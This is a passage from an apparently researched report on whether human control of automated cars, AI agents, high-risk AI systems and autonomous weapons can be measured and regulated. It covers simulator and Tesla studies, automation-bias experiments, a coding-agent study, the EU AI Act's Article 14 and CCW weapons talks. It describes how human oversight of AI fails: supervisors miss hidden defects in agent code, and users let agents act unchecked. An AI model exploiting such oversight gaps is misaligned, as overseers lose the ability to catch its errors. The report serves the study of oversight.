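Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked at ordinary driving tasks instead of safety features, and asked whether the car did what the driver wanted. They recorded 54 instances in which a driver described feeling safe. In 13 of these, about a quarter, the car had not done what the driver wanted. Feeling unsafe was more informative, since the car had not responded to the driver's reasons in any of the 37 instances in which a driver felt that way.

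Some of these drivers felt safe because they trusted themselves to intervene. One rested a foot on the accelerator nearly all the time to override sudden braking. Another braked when the car was slow to stop for a stop sign. Their sense of safety was evidence that they could step in, which matters for control, but not that the car tracked their reasons.

The two papers studied the same people and used a similar word search, but analyzed the resulting passages to answer different questions. A regulator relying on the 2025 result would treat a driver's confidence as a sign that the system works, while one relying on the 2024 result would not. The 2025 definition also includes the driver's feeling in tracking, so it can't be used to test independently whether feelings and tracking agree.

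### Drivers in a simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026, compares what drivers do with what they feel. Wearing virtual reality headsets, 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the Delft university community steered a simulated car that kept to 50 km/h along a country road. They had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. At some point in every automated drive, the car began to steer towards a motorcyclist without warning, and would hit them unless the driver intervened.

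The team compared two ways of sharing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both push on the wheel all the time, and each can sense the other's force. In traded control, the automation stops steering when the driver pushes hard enough, and resumes after the driver has relaxed for more than a second. Each person did one manual drive and four drives in each automated mode, for a total of 192 automated drives.

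After each automated drive, the driver rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the four properties:

- three concerned compatible representations: whether the car understood the driver, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they were working together;
- one concerned whether the driver had sufficient control;
- one concerned whether the driver felt responsible.

The other two asked about safety and trust. The moral domain was the same in both modes, so no statement covered it.

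The steering mode clearly affected drivers' behaviour. Under traded control, their reaction times were 1.33 standard deviations longer (p < 0.001), their strongest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations harder (p < 0.001), and they came closer in time to hitting the motorcyclist (0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.03). They intervened more often under shared control. Four other predictions about the two modes were not supported, including that shared control would produce less conflict, in which driver and automation push against each other.

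The link between behaviour and feelings was much weaker. The team had made 15 predictions about it and confirmed only one, that drivers would feel less understood when there was more conflict at the wheel (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). A second relationship was statistically significant but was the opposite of the prediction. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported a stronger sense of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). Neither slope is large, and about one false positive is expected from 15 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the finding about conflict meets the threshold of about 0.003 set by a standard correction for the number of tests.

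The slow reactions are still a reason for caution about measuring control by questionnaire. One explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and react late. But complacency alone would not predict that the same drivers gave shared control higher ratings for sufficient control and also reacted faster in it. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. If so, a system could score higher on a questionnaire because its drivers reacted late.

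The statement about feeling understood has a similar problem. The automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone, so it could not have understood the driver. The statement measured how comfortably the wheel's movements fitted the driver's expectations. A manufacturer could improve that rating by tuning the steering, without making the car respond to any additional reasons.

Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes. The researchers had told drivers beforehand that the automation might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene, which seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible. But people can feel responsible for a task they are unable to perform. The paper says that feeling in control does not by itself show that a system meets the conditions. It also calls its results preliminary evidence for a method, because the drivers were few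 and similar to one another and could not control the car's speed.

### Would two assessors agree?

A measure of human control should at least give similar results when two trained people apply it to the same case. There is little evidence on whether existing measures do.

The simulator team reports how well two researchers agreed in one part of its work. They read the drivers' written answers and separately judged whether each of 57 factors, such as "force against driver intention", was present. They agreed on 38 of them, or 67%. However, each had marked more than 80% of the factors as present, and two people ticking boxes at random at those rates would agree about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, was therefore slightly negative, at −0.20. The team preferred Gwet's AC1, which works better when nearly everything falls into one category.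 It was 0.54, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The preference is defensible, because the researchers had no factors that both marked as absent, which lowers kappa. They then settled their differences by discussion and ended with 47 factors. But even 0.54 is only moderate agreement about what people had written down, and whether a driver had meaningful control is surely harder to judge.

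The Tesla interviews show how such disagreements can arise. One driver described a car that stayed in the left lane as it became a turning lane, and then drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues write that the lane-keeping feature worked as intended, since it kept the car within a lane, yet they classify the case as one in which the feature did *not* work as intended. Either answer makes sense, depending on whether the intention is to stay in a lane or to stay in the correct one. They acknowledge that their analysis relied on their own judgement, and recommend that future studies compare the verdicts of separate coders.

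Agreement between assessors would not be enough to make a measure valid. Two assessors could both give a driver 9 out of 10 for sufficient control, and the driver might still have reacted too late to save the motorcyclist. But without agreement, a manufacturer that failed an assessment could reasonably ask for a different assessor.

### Where a pass mark could come from

None of these studies justifies a pass mark. The Tesla study sorts features by whether successes were frequent or failures "comparable" in number, but sets no limit on how many failures a system may have before it is out of control. The simulator study uses a threshold of 0.05 to decide whether a statistical relationship is likely to be real. That threshold does not define how quickly a driver must react or how high a rating must be.

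A regulator can justify a pass mark only if the measure is linked to an outcome that matters. Reaction time is linked to collisions. If a failure leaves the driver three seconds to avoid a collision, and steering clear takes one, the driver has two seconds to react. A regulator could then decide what share of drivers must react in that time. This decision would still involve a moral judgement about acceptable risk, much like the tolerance level that Simpson and Müller propose for weapons, but people could see what they were arguing about. A rating of 7 out of 10 for sufficient control has no comparable link to an outcome.

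A pass mark for reaction time would also cover only a small part of meaningful human control. It would show whether drivers can recover from one kind of failure, but not whether the car responds to the right reasons or whether anyone at the company understands it. Adding more measures would help, but someone would have to decide whether a good result on one can compensate for a bad result on another. Since Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard each property as necessary, excellent records should not make up for a driver who has no time to act. This is a reason to set a separate minimum for each property rather than a single total score.

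In June 2026, Lucas Suryana, who worked on several of these studies, defended a doctoral thesis on how vehicles could respond to human reasons, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026). In one of the propositions that accompany the thesis, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". That is probably right if control comes in degrees, but regulators do not need to require full control. Authorities approve brakes that sometimes fail because someone has decided how well brakes must work, but nobody has yet made and defended an equivalent decision for human control.

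Finding a failure is much easier than certifying that a system has none. A single drive in which the automation steers at a motorcyclist and the driver cannot stop it reveals a problem, but a certificate has to cover drives that nobody has observed. Suppose an inspector stages *n* independent failures and drivers prevent a crash every time. If drivers miss such failures with probability *p*, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 trials and a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 perfect trials therefore rule out only miss rates above roughly 1%, and only for the kind of failure the inspector staged and for drivers like those in the test.

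The existing methods are therefore better suited to finding faults than to certifying systems. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* suggests that manufacturers could submit experiments like its own as part of the safety case for type approval, and that authorities could respond to weak results by asking for a new design or more training. A regulator could already require manufacturers to test specified failures with a specified range of drivers, publish how often the drivers prevented a crash, and correct or explain each failure that drivers missed. Drivers' own ratings could help explain these misses but should not count towards approval.

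## Whether human supervisors can exercise the control that rules assign to them

Many rules on human control assign a person to watch a machine and step in when it goes wrong. The safety driver in Tempe had that job, and she had the training and the brake pedal to do it, but she looked up too late. If many people would eventually do the same, a rule that relies on a supervisor protects the public less than it seems to.

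### Why supervising a machine is hard

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". She saw that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and also takes away the practice they need to intervene well (recounted in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., *Looks Fine to Me*, 2026).

Supervisors may follow a machine's bad advice, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of commission, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention. Supervisors have little reason to pay close attention to the output of a machine that is nearly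 always right.

Supervisors can therefore become worse at catching failures as machines become more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a machine fails in 10 of 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches half of the failures, so 5 get through. An improved machine fails once in 1,000 tasks, but its bored supervisor catches only one failure in ten, so an average of 0.9 get through. The public is safer, but almost entirely because the machine fails less often.

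Software agents can also act faster than people can review their actions, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation." Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

### Following a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias by asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether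 its source had undergone "extensive testing and training".

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge can make people easier to sway, so a short training course might do the same, but the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone. Its main measure, switching, also includes cases where people used the advice to correct a wrong answer.

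In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had been to university. They used the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the survey group in 9.0%. These percentages include many rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and AI background.

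Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust of algorithms is the more common problem. The 45% figure is probably an overestimate, because it seems to count people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The comparison includes 516 cadet rounds, close to the roughly 524 in which cadets would have received any AI advice.

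The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment cannot show this because the cadets were volunteers, they differed from the public in other ways, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, since no one had to notice a problem without a prompt.

Experts doing their own job make such errors too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a mistake by following correct advice. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct judgements, but it made the resulting estimates worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which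 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

### How long drivers take to regain control

Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They define takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

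A 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases found that drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automated system. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79. Within studies, many drivers respond quickly but some take much longer, so a car designed for the average driver leaves some people without enough time. Heavy traffic also slowed takeovers in one experiment, where young drivers with nothing else to do took 3.52 seconds, compared with 2.58 in light traffic.

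Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control of an automated car. Drivers take over in 2.72 seconds on average, but a first turn of the wheel does not show that they have understood the situation. A 2013 study found that drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of what was around them, and a later study concluded that 7 seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real traffic. Liang and colleagues compared the time that several studies recommended with the time drivers took. On average, drivers took their first deliberate action after 2.65 seconds, and the recommendations left them another 6 seconds after that.

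If all drivers are given much more time, they may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. That might well be safer than the fixed period that vehicle regulations tend to use, but an inspector would then have to check the quality of the prediction as well as measure the time.

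Takeover studies also test drivers on an easier task, because the car alerts them when they need to take over. In Tempe the alert came too late to help. Without a timely alert, a driver first has to notice the problem, and the 2.72 seconds does not include the time this takes.

### Supervising AI agents

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people notice problems in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. One defective program, for example, added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

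Participants readily found the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| How far participants got with the hidden defects | Number of cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
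| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

A regulator who looked for signs of activity would have found a busy supervisor in 65 of the 71 cases. Many of these supervisors had rerun an example that could not reveal the defect, or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably separate participants who found the defect from those who missed it. Review time did, averaging 10.8 minutes for those who found it and 5.8 for those who missed it. But a supervisor could easily satisfy a rule requiring ten minutes per review by leaving the window open without checking the work.

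People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. The overall fix rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The tasks were short and artificial, and people might take more care with their own projects.

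Reports from everyday use suggest that people often exercise less control over AI agents than they are given. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user could not tell from the prompt what they were approving. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains.

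Users may still be supervising an agent after they stop approving each step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI company Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, perhaps because they have learned when to look. It is unclear whether they interrupt at the right moments, and in the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents found no more defects than the other participants.

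### When a supervisor shields the system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm when the oversight does not work. His argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) runs roughly as follows:

1. Algorithms that help to make important government decisions can be inaccurate, biased or too rigid, which is a reason to doubt that agencies should use them.
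2. Policies answer this doubt by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm.
3. People cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.
4. So the original problems remain, but the policy creates a false sense of security, and agencies can adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the evidence supports a moderate version of that step. Supervisors catch some errors and miss many, and they don't always defer to the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier habits. Green's conclusion holds even if supervisors are useful, as long as officials approve a system as if its supervisors caught nearly every error when nobody has measured how many they catch.

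The supervisor can also be a convenient person to blame after an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did. This protects the system's reputation, whether or not anyone intended this.

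Some operators do deserve blame, so each case requires asking how much control the operator had. Takeover studies help to answer this. A driver who gets one second's warning could hardly have done better, but one who ignores a takeover request for ten seconds probably could have. It also matters who taught the operator to rely on the machine. In 2003, accidents with the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace them partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established practice of using the automatic settings by default. Kahn and her co-authors add that if standing orders tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote the orders are at fault.

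Together, Green's and Elish's arguments pose a problem for anyone who drafts rules on human control, because the same supervisor can help an agency get a bad system approved and later take the blame for what it does.

### What might make supervision work

Training is the most common reply. The cadets' results give it some support. In the coding experiment, the success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did, though practice may account for part of the rise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training on cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, which makes sense, since a trainee who sees only correct output learns to accept it. Training seems less likely to help with hours of uneventful watching, as in Tempe.

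Interface design can make checking easier or move it to a better time. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An agent's approval prompt could show which files a command will delete instead of only the command.

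Limits on workload address fatigue and lost skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. It also recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output. Reviewers also have to be free to reject it, and an employee whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed per day has only formal authority to override the machine.

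None of these measures shows by itself that supervision works in a particular workplace. Showing that requires testing the person and the machine together, for instance by slipping known errors into ordinary work and counting how many the supervisors catch. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 pieces of code and 50 contain hidden defects. If reviewers catch 39%, as in the coding experiment, about 30 defective pieces get through. A regulator could then ask whether that is acceptable, and whether an extra automatic test would do better than the reviewers. The 39% would not carry over to another workplace, so each organisation would need to measure its own rate, and measure it again after major changes to the software or the workload.

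### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to write human oversight into a general law. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Providers must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

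- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The Act gives deployers, the organisations that use the system, a shorter duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, they must assign overseers who have competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified.

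The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system. Awareness is hard to observe and may not help much. The programmers in the coding experiment knew that passing the checks proved little, and still missed most of the hidden defects. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act places this duty on providers although design and context both cause the bias. For example, the maker of a hiring system can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how much time a recruiter has for each applicant.

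Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. An inspector can easily check for two signatures, but how much the second reviewer helps depends on how hard the errors are to catch. If each reviewer independently catches 75% of errors, both will miss about 6%. If each catches only 8%, as with the hardest task in the coding experiment, both will miss about 85%.

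None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the law its final approval in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

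Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A standard could therefore define what "effectively" means in practice. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and was open for public comment from August until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page. Its stated scope covers terms, requirements and guidance for every sector, and it mainly addresses organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Such a general document is unlikely to specify how quickly a particular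 supervisor must react or how many errors they must catch.

Until the standard is final, companies have to interpret Article 14 themselves. For hiring systems, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns it into questions about whether the provider has designed the interface to reduce automation bias, whether overseers know how the bias could harm applicants, and whether they can correct a ranking by hand. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. Answers to these questions would be far better evidence, but a company could answer yes to all of them without knowing how often its recruiters notice a wrong score.

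## Weapons negotiations: what states have agreed to require

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems built exclusively for military use, so any rule on human control of weapons has to come from elsewhere. States have been discussing such a rule in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The discussions concern lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has conducted them. The group adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a sentence.

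In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This meant drafting the content of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted the result in a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) on 4 September 2026, officially at least, since diplomats stopped the clock that evening and finished early on 5 September (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The report creates no legal duties, but it records what both the major military powers and their critics were willing to accept.

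### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, recounts that the US Department of Defense issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. This was a year before Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control". The policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is as vague as "meaningful", but judgement differs from control. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then leave the weapon alone, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does.

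In September 2025, Pakistan gave the group a way to distinguish human judgement from human control, according to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly. Under Pakistan's distinction, human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. It also includes setting the area, the duration and the type of target.

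The drafts combined "control" and "judgement". The November 2024 draft called for "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and by December 2025 this had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted report uses "control and human judgment", the phrase that the Chair, Türkiye and the United States all used when they described it. The new order matters because "human" now describes only the judgement. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep "human judgement and control", and this side argued that the other wording could let control mean something a machine does without human involvement.

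Both sides can interpret the result in their own way. Human Rights Watch describes the report as affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and Italy told the other states in September that humans exercise this control directly or indirectly. By that description, an operator with a stop button and a programmer who set a limit two years ago could both be exercising control. The word "meaningful" now appears mainly in statements by campaigners and humanitarian organisations, such as *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued during the November negotiations.

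### Which weapons the report covers

A rule can limit a weapon only if people can tell whether the rule covers it. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

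In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari regards this as a mixed success. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. In Sari's example, a military weather station sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors and computers, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, and a third machine may confirm it. Sari argues that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon system. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

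Regulators would find it hard to apply a duty to switch off or test "the system" if the system consists of whichever sensors happened to be connected when it fired. Sari adds that assets that are not weapons might need a legal review merely because they *may* feed into an attack.

The Chair also recorded how the group understood the paragraph, in remarks that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September. Under that understanding, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A weapon still meets the definition if a human chooses only a category of target, such as enemy tanks, because the machine still selects which tanks to attack. It apparently does not if the personnel themselves have picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. The same weapon could therefore be a LAWS when a commander sends it after any tank it finds,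 but not when the commander sends it after a column that scouts have just reported, even though its software might do exactly the same thing in both cases.

### The measures, applied to one munition

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, gives the fullest list of what states might have to do. The September report dropped or reworded several of the draft's clauses. But the draft turns the general requirement of judgement and control into particular measures, so we can check each measure against the five questions that must have answers before a requirement can be enforced.

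Suppose a commander expects enemy rocket launchers in a valley crossed by a public road and sends a munition to find a launcher. The orders let it search an area of 4 by 3 kilometres for 30 minutes and dive onto the first vehicle that matches its launcher profile. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself.

Two of the five questions have the same answer for every measure. First, the measures bind states, which "should" ensure them, so commanders, manufacturers and programmers have no duties under the draft. Second, each state checks its own conduct through its own legal reviews and incident investigations. How outsiders could check a weapon is a separate problem. The answers to the other three questions differ by measure.

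| Measure in the December draft | What must be the case for the munition | How someone could observe it | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate and control effects | Those responsible can foresee and control what it will do in this valley | Test results, and the commander's reasoning before launch | "Adequately": a judgement |
| Limit types of target | It attacks only rocket launchers | Its target profiles, and video of the strike | The list is definite, but how reliably it must match targets is a judgement |
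| Limit duration | It stops after 30 minutes | Its clock and flight log | A number, which the commander chooses |
| Limit the area | It stays within 12 square kilometres | Its position log | A number, which the commander chooses |
| Limit the number of engagements | It attacks once | A count of the attacks | A number, which the commander chooses |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | It does not rewrite its own orders | A comparison of the orders with the log | "Significantly": a judgement |
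| Deactivation | Someone can switch it off in time, or it disables itself | Tests of the radio link and the timer | A number for the timer; "timely" is a judgement |

### Anticipating and limiting effects

The December draft prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". A separate provision directed states to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could "adequately" anticipate and control its effects.

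The commander can quantify one of these effects. Suppose 20 civilian trucks an hour use the road, and the munition's software mistakes 1 truck in 200 for a launcher. Ten trucks pass in 30 minutes, so the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. If the search lasts three hours, 60 trucks pass and the chance rises to about 26%. The draft gives no guidance on whether 5% is low enough. Under IHL, the answer depends partly on how much the attacker gains by destroying a launcher, so it varies between attacks.

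Applying the 5% figure also means assuming that each mistake is independent of the others. 한겨레21 gives the example of a weapon trained to attack snow-covered military trucks, which might also attack a civilian truck with a white cloth over it. If many trucks on this road have white covers, an error rate measured on another road is of very little use. A commander who knew only the average error rate would have anticipated the weapon's effects only nominally.

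The prohibition was removed in September. Israel wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm using the information available before an attack. An attack can be lawful, it said, even if the attacker does not foresee what the weapon will do, because the unexpected often happens on a battlefield. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already said that states may use LAWS only in accordance with IHL. Austria replied that the disputed clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

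Israel had a point about the wording. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, prohibits weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires, but that provision does not mention anticipating those effects. Still, a commander probably could not limit a weapon's effects without some idea of what they will be. The American objection is accurate and would apply to most of the draft, but a clause that repeats the law can still be useful if it helps a commander know what to ask about an unfamiliar kind of weapon.

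The adopted report requires that people *can* understand the use and anticipated effects of a LAWS in different circumstances, according to the Chair's summary in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Chair explained on 3 September that the revised text called for a weapon that can be understood because it is difficult to ensure that someone does understand it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). The tracing condition has the same ambiguity, and the Chair's choice resembles its lenient reading, which only requires that someone be in a position to understand. An army could meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if the commander in the valley has not read it.

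A related clause would have required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their LAWS work. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions from AI and robotics, defining traceability, for instance, as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone could reconstruct them. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Italy argued that people who understand how a system reaches its results can find and correct its biases. The adopted report contains none of the four terms. The omission of traceability is the oddest, because record-keeping is the part of tracing that a law can specify most easily, as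 the logs from the Tempe crash showed.

### Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks

Limits on targets, time and area have the longest history of agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the GGE's 2023 report already included limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. In the munition's case, anyone with access to the log could check these limits by confirming that it flew for 28 minutes, never left the box, and struck once.

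But the draft sets no maximum duration or area. The commander chose 30 minutes and 12 square kilometres, and could have chosen three days and 1,000 square kilometres if someone had judged that the effects would still be adequately foreseeable. An investigator can therefore use the log to establish that the munition operated as ordered, but not whether the orders were reasonable.

States have good reasons not to write a single area limit into an agreement. Twelve square kilometres of desert may contain no civilians, while one square kilometre of a town may contain thousands. At sea, a weapon might have to search a far larger area to find one ship, so a limit strict enough for a town would be unreasonably small there. States could set different limits for different surroundings, but the December draft does not do this.

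The commander's list of target types has one entry, launchers, but the munition attacks whatever its software *classifies* as a launcher. A limit on target types is only as strict as the software is accurate, so a regulator would need both the list and the software's error rate, measured on vehicles like those on this road.

Another measure in the draft would confine LAWS to a defined perimeter and restrict them to "military objects". Read literally, this might rule out attacks on people, including enemy soldiers, who are not objects. That would be a large restriction for a subordinate clause, and the states probably did not all understand it that way. The usual legal term is "military objective", and IHL generally allows attacks on combatants too.

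In September, negotiators dropped the limit on the number of engagements, which was one of the better clauses from a regulator's point of view. The limit hardly matters for a munition with one warhead, which can attack only once. But suppose a vehicle carries eight of these munitions and launches another after each strike. If the software mistakes white-covered trucks for launchers, the system could destroy eight trucks before anyone looks at the results. A limit of one would not change the chance of the first mistake, but a person would have to review the first strike before the second. The time and area limits don't guarantee that pause. Engagements are also easy to count, and capping them addresses Article 36's old worry that "an attack" might grow to cover everything a machine does over a long period.

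### Changing the orders during the mission

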